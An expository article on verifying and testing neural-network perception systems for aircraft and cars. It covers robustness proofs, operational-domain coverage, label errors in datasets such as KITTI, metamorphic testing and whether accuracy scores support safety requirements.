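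Inputs that switch on the same neurons go through the same linear formula, so they form a class that the network treats alike in a strict sense. The small cockpit network has three of these classes, depending on whether the weighted sum 2·low + slow + gear_up is at most 2, between 2 and 3, or above 3. But a network with 1,000 such neurons could have as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ classes, and its answer can change even within one class. The classes also don't correspond to anything in the requirements, so a tester cannot derive them from "daylight" or "dry road".

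### Boundary values and invalid inputs

Boundary-value testing has a similar problem. Each of the 150,528 numbers in an image lies between 0 and 255, so the boundary tests would use images made entirely of 0s and 255s. There are 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ such images, and nearly all look like coloured static. The important boundary is where the network's answer changes from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian", but no requirement gives its location, and training moves it.

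Testers can use the limits of the ODD instead. Kaakai and colleagues distinguish edge cases, where one parameter is at its limit, from corner cases, where several are at their limits. Some corner cases cannot occur. In the take-off example, an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet would need a runway at that altitude, and there are none.

In ordinary software, boundary tests catch thresholds that a programmer got wrong. The runway detector has no hand-written threshold at 3 nautical miles, but boundary tests are still worth running because errors may gather near the limits, where training images are scarce. Cappi and colleagues found few images in which the runway filled much of the picture, and warned that this could affect learning for aircraft close to the runway. A tester looking for weak spots should therefore test where the data are thin, which may be in the middle of a range.

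Robustness tests with invalid inputs are also harder to define. A range check can reject a height of −1 feet, but it can't reject a foggy image sent to a network meant for clear weather, because the image is still a valid grid of numbers. To catch such images, engineers need either a separate detector for unfamiliar images, which may itself be a trained network, or another source of information about the weather.

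The sign classifier shows how a project can count the robustness objective as met with little evidence. DO-178C requires the executable code to be robust with respect to its low-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues covered this objective by testing the trained network and listed methods for analysing robustness and detecting unfamiliar inputs as future work.

### What a proof of local robustness covers

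If one test result cannot be assumed to hold for nearby inputs, engineers can try to prove a property, such as local robustness, that covers all of those inputs at once. A network F is locally robust at an input x₀, for a distance ε, if F gives the same answer for x₀ and for every input x whose components each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. Other distance measures give other versions of the property.

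The cockpit network is small enough to show how a proof works. Treat its inputs as slightly noisy numbers instead of exact 0s and 1s, and count the warning as on if the output is above 0.5. Take the "forgotten gear" case (low = 1, slow = 0, gear_up = 1) and let ε be 0.05. The proof follows the range of possible values through the network:

- The weighted sum 2·low + slow + gear_up is 3 at x₀, and lies between 2.8 and 3.2.
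- p = max(0, sum − 2) lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
- q = max(0, sum − 3) lies between 0 and 0.2.
- The output p − q is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the warning stays on.

These four lines of arithmetic cover infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do. But with ε = 0.1, the same method only guarantees an output of at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which doesn't prove robustness. The network is robust at that distance, with a true minimum of 0.6. The method fails because it combines the lowest p with the highest q, which can't occur together. Exact methods avoid this error but need a lot of computation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that the computation needed by Reluplex, an early exact solver, grows exponentially with the size of the network, and that a comparison of tools for collision-avoidance networks found none that was both exact and scalable.

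If ε is one step of brightness, each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image can stay the same or move one step either way, so a single proof covers about 10⁷¹'⁸²⁰ images. There are about 10³⁶²'⁵⁰⁷ possible images of that size, so the proof covers roughly one in 10²⁹⁰'⁶⁸⁷ of them. Most of the rest are static that no camera will produce, but there are still far too many useful images to verify one by one.

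The proof also doesn't show that the answer is right. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post can be provably robust in that mistake. The proof doesn't cover changes that look small to a person but are large in pixel values, either. If the camera moves by one pixel, values at the edge of a white runway marking can jump by more than 100 steps. Engineers can define robustness to shifts, rotation or overall brightness instead, but each needs its own proof.

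No useful network can be locally robust at every input, because only a network that always gives the same answer could be. A runway image can be turned into an image of empty fields by changing one pixel value by one step at a time. If the network gives those two images different answers, then somewhere along the way two neighbouring images must also get different answers, and the network is not robust at either. Developers therefore have to choose the inputs at which they require robustness, so they still have to decide which inputs represent the ODD.

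Regulators ask for related evidence without prescribing this definition. In a concept paper quoted in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, EASA expects developers to verify a trained model's stability across the whole ODD and its robustness in adverse conditions, including with inputs from outside the expected distribution. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the FAA's list of characteristics, which includes sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input does.

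### Covering combinations of conditions

Testers can at least count the ODD's parameters. Ten parameters with five values each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Pairwise testing needs fewer tests because it requires only that every pair of values from any two parameters occur together in some test. Two five-valued parameters have 25 pairs, so a test set needs at least 25 tests. Ten parameters need a few more, because 25 tests can cover every pair for at most six such parameters.

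*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that EASA's anticipated means of compliance call for coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters. Pairwise testing works for ordinary software when one or two conditions are enough to trigger a fault. Nobody has established that this condition holds for image networks, and a detector could conceivably fail only when a dark coat, night and rain occur together.

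Recent work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) has measured how well existing data cover an ODD. The most recent study, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), tests whether the data follow the distribution that the ODD prescribes for each parameter. It used about 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters for each of two experimental collision-avoidance systems and divided most parameters into 100 bins. For the relative altitude of the two aircraft, the data filled 89.65% of the bins, but most of the data had the aircraft within 500 feet of the same altitude, while the prescribed distribution spread over 2,800 feet either way.

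The researchers compared the distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all bins of P·log(P/Q), where P is the share of cases that should be in a bin and Q is the share actually in it. The divergence is zero for a perfect match, and they treated 0.5 or more as a failure. The divergence for relative altitude was 1.04.

The verdict depends on the measure, though. On a second measure, Cramér's V, relative altitude scored 0.17 and passed as "good". This figure looks too low. By the study's formula, it would mean that moving about 8% of the data to other bins would produce a perfect match, which does not fit data so heavily bunched near level. The chi-squared test, an option in EASA's guidance, was too strict. With so many rows, it rejected even a parameter whose distribution was almost exactly as prescribed.

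Experts chose the target distributions for this demonstration, and it isn't obvious that a good test set should match them. Collisions happen in encounters near the same altitude, so a safety engineer might want those encounters overrepresented. Mirroring normal operation and concentrating on danger serve different purposes, and one test set can't fully do both.

Four months earlier, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, had examined combinations. Their system advises a pilot to climb or descend, using five inputs: relative altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the aircraft are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into bins gave 55,296,000 combinations. They reduced this in two steps:

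| Step | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| Starting point: all five inputs | 55,296,000 |
| Ignore the previous advice and assume that the other aircraft flies level | 192,000 |
| Remove encounters too far apart in altitude to become a conflict, and those in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically | 76,416 |

The 1.97 million rows of data covered only 2,001 (2.62%) of the remaining combinations. The simulations had not been designed for coverage, so this result is weak evidence of what a planned campaign could achieve, but it does show that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its coverage. The method's most useful output is the list of uncovered combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

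The reductions are more questionable than the percentage. The altitude limit is sound within its assumptions, because it follows from how fast an aircraft can climb or descend, whatever the network advises. With 10 seconds left and a maximum rate of 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft more than about 630 feet above or below the other can't reach it. Removing aircraft that are moving apart is less safe, because it assumes they will keep moving apart. A faulty network could tell the lower aircraft to climb, and tests restricted to the remaining combinations would not reveal this. Ignoring the previous advice is also risky, because in the version of the system described in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the previous advice determines which of several networks runs. Tests could therefore fill every bin without running every network.

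Even complete coverage would not show that the network is correct, because a bin counts as covered once a single data point falls in it. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient, and explain why with a model from conventional testing. In that model, a test reveals a fault only if it reaches the fault, the fault disturbs the program's state, and the disturbance shows in the output. Filling a bin achieves only the first step. They add that inputs close together in the ODD, and so possibly in the same bin, may be far apart inside the network, as happens with adversarial examples.

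For scenario-based methods for cars, *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures by De Gelder and colleagues. The first estimates how much of the ODD the recorded driving scenarios cover, and the second estimates how much of the recorded driving fits into the catalogue of scenario types. The second can expose gaps in the catalogue, because driving that fits no type is evidence that the catalogue is incomplete, but it cannot reveal a condition that the recordings don't contain.

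Older geometric measures, which Stefani and colleagues review, have simpler flaws. One uses the smallest convex shape that contains all the data points, so adding points inside it does not increase coverage, however empty the interior is. Another uses a sphere around each point and can give coverage above 100%, depending on the radius. A 2023 project by EASA and Collins Aerospace instead divided the ODD into subspaces and checked that each contained enough examples, but it did not specify the subspaces' size and judged the result by eye.

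## Who decides whether a test output is correct?

For the cockpit warning, HLR-12 specifies the expected result of every test. For a pedestrian detector, the expected result usually comes from a person who looked at the photograph and drew a box around everyone they saw. Testers use the term "test oracle" for whatever determines whether an output is correct.

### The oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr et al., 2015) defines an oracle as a function that takes a test and the system's response and returns true if the response is acceptable. It need not have an answer for every test. The paper compares real oracles with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right but that nobody can know except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct according to the ground truth, so an unsound oracle lets failures pass. It is complete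 if it accepts everything that is correct, so an incomplete oracle raises false alarms. In general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

Elaine Weyuker described the difficulty in 1982, when she called a program "non-testable" if it has no oracle or working out the correct output is too hard in practice. Barr and colleagues found 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012, but only 56 dealt with how to manage without an automatic one, where the last resort is to have a person judge the output.

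Perception software relies on human judgment for almost every test, because nobody has a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. The annotator's label takes the place of the requirement, so a passed test shows that the network's output matches the label. If the annotator overlooked a child, a network that also misses the child passes, and a network that detects the child is marked as raising a false alarm.

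### How often labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated the share of wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Checking millions of labels by hand would have cost too much, so they used models to pick out suspects:

1. For each dataset, a model estimated the probability of every possible label for examples it had not trained on.
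2. From these probabilities, the researchers estimated how often one class was mislabelled as another, and so how many labels were wrong.
3. They flagged that many examples, starting with those where the model most strongly preferred another label.
4. Five paid online workers looked at each flagged example, or at a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. If fewer than three saw what the label described, the researchers counted an error.

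The workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10.12% for a set of sketches. ImageNet's validation set, which researchers often use for testing, had 2,916 errors in 50,000 images, or about 6%. These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the examples that the models did not flag. A model that had learned the same mistake as the annotators would not have flagged it.

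Most workers agreed on a different label for only 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet label errors. For the rest, most workers saw both the original label and the model's suggestion, most saw neither, or the workers could not agree. About half of the wrong labels therefore had no clear replacement.

### Labels in driving data

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrian labels in 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. For every candidate box, 11 people judged whether it showed a real human and another 11 judged what the person was doing, with extra answers for disputed cases. The original labels contained 896 pedestrians. The researchers found another 228 pedestrians with no label and 156 with badly fitting boxes.

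Those figures leave out people less than 25 pixels tall and areas that the original annotators had marked as unlabelled. The number of missing pedestrians falls to 42 under the strictest criteria and rises to 683 if everyone counts. Many of these omissions were not mistakes, because they followed the original annotation instructions, but a car still has to avoid the people left out.

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 7,481 KITTI training images for seven kinds of object, which raised the number of labelled objects from 39,597 to 63,348. Detectors trained on the original labels scored far worse against the new ones. One of them, YOLOv8-L, fell from 74.7 to 26.7 out of 100, although its outputs were the same. Grounding DINO, a general detector that finds objects described in words, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because many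 of its supposed false alarms were real objects.

The researchers suggest that the detectors trained on KITTI had adapted to its original labels. If so, the detectors learned to ignore what the annotators had ignored, and a test set with the same omissions could not reveal this.

More annotators can correct slips. In an example from *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), four annotators labelled one figure as a pedestrian and its neighbour as a bicycle, and a fifth swapped the two labels. But *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes cases where no correct label can be observed. Under a common rule, a cyclist with at least one foot on the ground counts as a pedestrian. If a parked car hides the cyclist's feet, no number of annotators can apply the rule. More rules would cover some of these cases, but annotators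 make more mistakes when they have to remember a long guide.

Schwirten and colleagues found that removing highly ambiguous people from a detector's training data improved it on most measures, and removing them from the test data improved every score. But ambiguous people are disproportionately those partly hidden behind other objects, and the retrained detector was worse at finding heavily hidden people. A safety test that excluded ambiguous people would leave out cases such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

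Annotators disagree more when they must judge something the image doesn't show directly. In *PSI* (2021), 74 annotators judged whether pedestrians intended to cross. In over 30% of cases, disagreement exceeded 50% at some moment, so no answer had majority support at that point. In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three annotators listed the acceptable driving actions for each of 1,768 scenes, and their lists were identical for 78.51%. Even a single extra action counted as a disagreement, but the other 380 scenes had no expected result until the annotators settled their differences.

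### When the label, the tolerance and safety disagree

An object detector's bounding box almost never matches a hand-drawn one exactly, so testers need a tolerance. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Testers commonly count an IoU of 0.5 or higher as a match.

Suppose an adult and a child are standing hand in hand at the roadside, 10 metres from the car, with the child nearer the road. A litter bin hides part of the child, and the annotator labels only the adult, with a box 40 pixels wide and 120 high. At this distance a pixel corresponds to 1.5 centimetres. Three networks give different outputs:

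| Network's output | Result of the test | Consequence for safety |
|---|---|---|
| The adult's box, 12 pixels too far from the road | Match (IoU 0.54) | The adult seems 18 cm further from the road, and the child is missing |
| One box, 84 pixels wide, around both people | No match (IoU 0.48), so one missed pedestrian and one false alarm | The car stays clear of both people |
| An exact box for each person | One match and one false alarm | The car has the correct positions |

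The first network is the only one with a perfect result, and it is the most dangerous. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because any value low enough to accept the second network's box also accepts the first network's. IoU treats an error towards the road like an error away from it. A better requirement would be that the box extends at least as far towards the road as the person does. The second network would pass, but so would a network that boxed only the adult exactly, because the child has no label.

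A stricter threshold also requires more precise labels. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), researchers corrected the labels on 97 KITTI images, adjusting 494 of the original 566 boxes to fit the visible objects better. At a high threshold, a detector could fail because an annotator drew a box imprecisely.

### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing avoids the need for a correct answer by checking a relation between two outputs. The invariance requirements for image networks are relations of this kind. To test the pedestrian detector, an engineer would:

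1. Run the detector on a photograph and record the pedestrians it finds.
2. Add light fog to the photograph with image-editing software.
3. Run the detector again.
4. Report a failure if a pedestrian has disappeared or moved.

Comparing a detector's output on a photograph with its output on the same photograph with added fog can expose sensitivity to fog in any number of unlabelled photographs. It can't expose a pedestrian whom the detector misses both times. The comparison also assumes that the answer should stay the same, which is false if the fog is thick enough to hide the pedestrian.

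*DeepTest* (2017) applied the idea to three networks from a public self-driving competition that steer a car from camera images. Ideally, fog, rain or a small shift of the image would leave the steering angle unchanged. Since a car can safely steer at slightly different angles, the researchers relaxed the relation to:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ is the human label for the steering angle, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered image, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ is a number the engineer chooses. With λ set to 5, the three networks produced 6,339 violations. The researchers reviewed them and judged 130, about 2%, to be false alarms, though they called this review subjective and approximate.

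The number of violations depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Simple changes such as blur or brightness | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

The networks' outputs are the same in every row. The formula measures errors against the human label, so this version of the method still needs labels. It also gives a less accurate network a wider tolerance, because the network's own error sets the limit. The study reports an MSE of 0.06 for one network, Chauffeur, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. Taken at face value, this means that with λ at 5, Chauffeur could be almost 14 degrees off before the test reported a violation. This wide tolerance helps explain why so few reports were false alarms.

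Another weakness is the filter the researchers used to exclude changes that alter the correct answer, such as large rotations. They counted simple changes only if the network's average error on the changed images stayed close to its error on the originals. The filter would therefore also have excluded violations from a harmless change that made the network fail on nearly every image. They did not apply the filter to fog or rain.

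Newer tools use generative AI to alter the test images, and errors in those images are a different source of false alarms. In *DILLEMA* (2025), people judged 99.7% of a random sample of 300 altered images to be valid. Among the images that the tested network got wrong, they judged only 82.7% valid, so about one apparent failure in six was a false alarm. The network is more likely to get a botched image wrong, so botched images are overrepresented among the failures. A tool's overall validity rate can therefore be much higher than the share of its reported failures that are real.

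*AutoMT* (2025) used large language models to build driving tests automatically. People rated 64.5% of 118 altered scenes above neutral for consistency with the originals, and some complained of blurry, unnaturally smooth images. Agreement between raters was only fair, with a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The tests were meant to reduce the need for human judgement, but people still had to judge whether a failure was real.

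### A second model as judge

Another substitute is to run a second, independently developed program on the same input and investigate any difference. Testers call the second program a pseudo-oracle because it may be wrong too. If two detectors disagree about a pedestrian, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. They may also agree because both made the same error.

Shared errors are a serious concern for networks because developers often train them on the same data. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced systematic labeling mistakes more often than smaller ones. Two large networks could therefore agree on the same wrong label.

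Penquitt and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can find errors in labels. The best practical method simply listed Grounding DINO's detections that had no matching label, starting with the most confident. On KITTI, 57% of the listed detections were real label errors, and the method found 62% of all such errors. On Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, the figures were 28% and 44%. Three specialised methods did worse.

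Having a person review the model's suggestions helps, but people tend to accept what a model proposes. For kitchen objects in one dataset, annotators who saw the model's proposed class gave it 16.8 percentage points more support than those who saw no proposal. The effect did not appear in the KITTI dataset, so the size of the bias depends on the objects.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, could in principle judge any test without special training. But in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), degrading the images reduced people's accuracy on perception questions from 47.67% to 38.32%, while the scores of most of the 12 models hardly changed. An oracle whose answers stay the same when the image gets worse may not be relying on it. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) reports more direct evidence from open-source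 models, which tended to answer yes, did little better than chance on negated questions, and gave confident driving decisions without any image.

These results do not show how well the strongest current models would do as judges. But before using one, a developer would need trusted labels to measure its error rate. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.5-preview and LLaVA against human labels and found invented objects, missed objects and wrong counts. Two people each labeled half of the images, so no image had a second annotator to catch mistakes.

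### Simulation and reference sensors

In a simulator, the engineer places a pedestrian 9 metres from the car, renders the camera image, and compares the detector's output with the known position. The label is exact, and the engineer can stage situations too dangerous to try on a road. These tests can catch missed pedestrians and wrong positions in any scene the simulator can produce.

The simulator records where everything is, whether or not the camera could see it. If a van completely hides a pedestrian, the records still list the pedestrian, and the detector fails the test unless the engineer has decided how much of a person must be visible. Passing the test also shows only that the detector works on rendered images. Schwirten and colleagues note that artificial street scenes are less diverse than real ones, so human labels remain the usual standard.

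Reference sensors can independently measure a real scene. For the runway detector, an engineer could calculate where the runway's corners should appear in the image from the runway's surveyed position and the aircraft's satellite navigation position. Nobody would have to draw a box, but any measurement error would carry over into the label. If the recorded direction of the camera is wrong by 0.1 degrees, the calculated runway is almost 10 metres off at 3 nautical miles, but only 26 centimetres off at 0.08 nautical miles.

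On a test car, a laser scanner can measure the distance to an object in the car's path and show that the detector missed it. This check suits a requirement to detect every obstacle, but for HLR-20 someone still has to decide whether the object is a pedestrian. The scanner can also miss small or distant objects that a camera would show.

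## Do accuracy scores show that a safety requirement is met?

Not by themselves. Even with perfect labels, a test of a pedestrian detector produces a score, such as the share of pedestrians it found. A safety requirement describes what must not happen on the road, and might read:

- **SG-2.** The car shall not hit a pedestrian who comes into view while the car still has room to stop.

Whether the car meets SG-2 depends on its speed, the pedestrian's distance and the time the detector takes to find them. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs almost 14 metres to stop. HLR-20 requires detection within 10 metres, which is enough to stop only below about 43 km/h, even if the brakes act instantly. A detector could therefore score 100% on HLR-20 while the car violates SG-2.

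### What the scores measure

To score a detector, testers match its boxes with the labelled ones, using either the overlap (IoU) or the distance between the boxes' centres. A matched detection is a true positive (TP), a detection without a label is a false positive (FP), and a label without a detection is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

- **Precision** = TP / (TP + FP), the share of detections that are real.
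- **Recall** = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector finds.

The detector gives each box a confidence score, and the software ignores boxes that score below a threshold chosen by the developer. A lower threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁)·Pₙ, where Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision at the nth threshold, starting from the strictest. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over several kinds of object.

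Suppose a scene contains four pedestrians and the detector outputs four boxes. Ranked by confidence, the first, second and fourth boxes are correct and the third is false. Each correct box adds 0.25 to recall, at precisions of 1, 1 and 0.75, so average precision (AP) is 0.69. AP would be the same whether the missed pedestrian is on a pavement 60 metres away or in the car's lane 8 metres ahead. AP also averages over many confidence thresholds, while the car's software uses only one.

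Some accuracy scores leave out important pedestrians. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) criticises the common practice of scoring detectors on a "reasonable" subset of street scenes, because that subset can exclude a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car.

### Runs of missed frames

Failing to detect a pedestrian is dangerous mainly when the system misses the same person several frames in a row. A single miss is rarely dangerous, because at 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves only 46 centimetres before the next image arrives.

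If a pedestrian is always in view, a detector with 99.9% recall that processes 108,000 frames an hour misses the pedestrian in 108 of them. Suppose three misses in a row create a hazard. If misses are independent, the expected number of such runs is about 0.0001 an hour (0.001³ × 108,000), or one in about 9,300 hours. If misses always come in threes, there are 36 an hour, over 300,000 times as many.

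Real detectors fall somewhere in between. If c is the chance that one miss follows another, the expected number of runs of three or more is 108·(1 − c)·c² an hour:

| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Runs of three or more misses |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent misses) | One in 9,300 hours |
| 1% | One in 94 hours |
| 10% | About one an hour |
| 50% | 13.5 an hour |

Recall is 99.9% in every row. The correlation between errors decides how often the hazard occurs, and recall contains no information about it.

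A network's errors on consecutive images are likely to be correlated, because the images are nearly identical and a frozen network computes the same function on each. Some causes of error, such as a falling raindrop, have usually left the picture by the next frame, but others, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, are still there.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software drops the vehicle only after the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses then lead to a crash. If misses were independent, a detector with only 90% recall would produce a run of 14 about once in a billion hours at 30 frames a second. That rate would be extremely low for such a poor detector, and it comes entirely from the assumption of independence.

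In simulations of one vehicle following another, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate for the leading vehicle reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021) builds this into a safety argument by defining each hazard as a driving situation combined with the sequences of misperceptions that would cause harm in it.

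Testers need labelled video to measure runs of consecutive misses. nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, has labels only every half second, or once every 15 frames at 30 frames a second. A run of three misses can fall entirely between two labels.

### Scores that weight errors by danger

Several groups have tried to make accuracy scores better reflect safety, most simply by taking distance into account. In *From Evaluation to Verification*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues tested a network that classifies every pixel of a simulated street scene. The greatest distance within which it found every pedestrian was 54 metres if an IoU of 0.15 counted as finding someone, and 33 metres at an IoU of 0.5.

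This measure resembles a safety requirement because one missed pedestrian at close range greatly worsens the result instead of being averaged out. However, the closest missed pedestrian sets the distance, so further testing can only shorten it. The test set had 1,196 pedestrians, all in daylight and in the same simulated town as the training images.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, also considered movement. They gave each object a criticality between 0 and 1:

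κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

Here κ_d depends on the object's current distance, κ_r on how close it will pass if neither vehicle changes its velocity, and κ_t on how soon it will do so. Each falls from 1 to 0 as its quantity rises to a limit the user chooses. With a distance limit of 20 metres, a car 18 metres away has a criticality of 1 if it is heading straight for the vehicle and 0.19 if it is driving away. Missing the approaching car therefore counts about five times as much.

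Nine car detectors were ranked on nuScenes by a weighted score, using 1,500 combinations of limits. When a detection had to be within half a metre of the true position, this ranking differed from the average precision (AP) ranking in 567 combinations. With a tolerance of 4 metres, it differed in 1,425. But the best detectors were almost tied. At 4 metres, the top two had APs of 0.889 and 0.886, and their weighted scores were 0.926 and 0.929 in one of the combinations that changed the ranking most. The experiment shows that AP is a poor basis for choosing between good detectors, but it doesn't show that the weighted score reveals large differences in safety.

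The formulas also give odd results. A car 50 metres away that approaches at walking pace on a collision course gets the maximum criticality, because a single component equal to 1 is enough. Weighted recall is the total criticality that the detector estimated for the objects it found, divided by the total true criticality of all the objects. If there are two cars, each with a true criticality of 0.5, and the detector misses one and overestimates the other as 1, its weighted recall is 100%.

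Instead of choosing weights by hand, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, used a planner, which is software that decides where the car will go. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a planner on recorded drives to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, given the true positions of the objects around it.
2. Run the planner twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output.
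3. Measure how far the two sets of predicted positions differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The resulting score, called PKL, is zero for a perfect detector. A phantom car in the vehicle's path raises it sharply, while one in a nearby car park barely affects it. The researchers compared PKL with nuScenes's own detection score on 75 scenes, chosen because the two scores differed on which set of errors was more dangerous. People recruited online agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. However, the researchers doubted that all of them understood the task, and the responses were opinions about danger, not crash data. Because PKL measures changes in the vehicle's plan rather than harm, it can rise both when the car brakes for nothing and when it fails to brake for a person.

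*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. The rankings by PKL and mAP had a correlation of 0.93, but only 0.47 among detectors with an mAP above 0.45. A developer choosing among the best detectors would therefore often pick a different one depending on which score they used.

In Guo and colleagues' results, the mAP of MonoDIS, a camera-only detector, fell from 0.30 overall to 0.08 at night, yet its PKL improved from 1.79 to 1.22. They suggest that planning is easier at night because there are fewer objects. A score that improves when detection gets this much worse can't support a claim that the car is safe in the dark. Guo and colleagues also reported medians to limit the influence of outliers, which is reasonable for comparing detectors but hides the rare frames with very poor scores that matter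 most for safety.

Scores like PKL also depend on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that such scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same planner. A carmaker that updated its planner would have to score its detector again.

*LSM* (2024) scores the safety of lane detection by combining detection quality with speed and lane type. In one constructed case, the safety score was 0.95 although precision and recall were low. In another, the score was zero even though the detection range was long enough, because the car's speed put vulnerable road users at risk. *EPSM* (2025) includes the probable severity of a collision, estimated from real pedestrian accidents. It also combines several measures of criticality, because no single one works well in every scenario.

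Developers can also use criticality in training. In *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024) increased the penalty for errors on pedestrians whom the car might soon hit. They calculated the earliest moment at which the car and the pedestrian could meet. This measure alone made someone right beside a slow car seem safe, because the car can't get far in a few seconds, so they added distance to the calculation.

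They report that two detectors missed fewer critical pedestrians and did no worse on the others. Oddly, though, their formula increases the penalty least for the pedestrians the network misses most badly. For a pedestrian with the maximum criticality, it multiplies the usual penalty by 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. The penalty becomes ten times larger when p is 0.9 but only 11% larger when p is 0.1.

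### Why the standards set no failure rate for software

A developer could still write a score into a requirement:

- **HLR-21.** The software shall detect at least 99.9% of pedestrians within 30 metres.

DO-178C sets no failure rate for any software level and offers no way to derive one. It warns that developing software to a level does not give it a failure rate that safety assessors can use in their calculations, as they do with hardware. Hardware wears out, so engineers can observe how many of a thousand identical valves fail in a year. Software faults are design errors rather than wear, and each one causes a failure whenever an input triggers it.

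Salay and Czarnecki note that programmed software has an error rate too, but ISO 26262 focuses on methods that prevent faults, find and repair them, or stop them from causing failures, rather than on measuring that rate. When a requirements-based test fails, the team has to find the cause and correct it or explain the discrepancy. DO-178C allows software into service with known problems, but the developer must report each one and assess its effect on safety.

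Suppose testers run the detector on 100,000 labelled pedestrians and it misses 100. Under HLR-20, these are 100 known wrong outputs, and no faulty line of code explains any of them. Retraining may correct some and introduce others. HLR-21 allows the same 100 misses, so nobody has to investigate them, and the score would be the same even if all 100 were people in wheelchairs.

Reviewers can reduce this problem by requiring a minimum recall for each group and by examining every miss, even when the total is within the limit. However, engineers still have to justify the 99.9%. To derive it from SG-2, they would need to know how often pedestrians step into the road and how long runs of misses last.

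Regulators have nevertheless begun to ask for statistics. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA defines learning assurance, its counterpart to development assurance for trained networks, as confidence that the network meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance". The FAA's list of characteristics includes two statistical measures, expected error and level of confidence.

### How much failure-free testing would be enough?

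If a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%. If p were higher, a run with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. One failure in n tests raises the upper bound on p to about 4.7/n.

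Even a test with no misses can be weak evidence. If all 1,196 simulated pedestrians in *From Evaluation to Verification* had been within the 33 metres and the sample had been perfectly representative, detecting every one would only show that the miss rate was below 0.25%. The detector could still be worse than the one with 99.9% recall, which misses 0.1%.

For aircraft, the safety targets are rates per flight hour. Safety assessors apply them to aircraft functions and not to software, but they show how long a developer would have to test to demonstrate the same rate for a program:

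| Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free test time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 hours (125 days) |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) |

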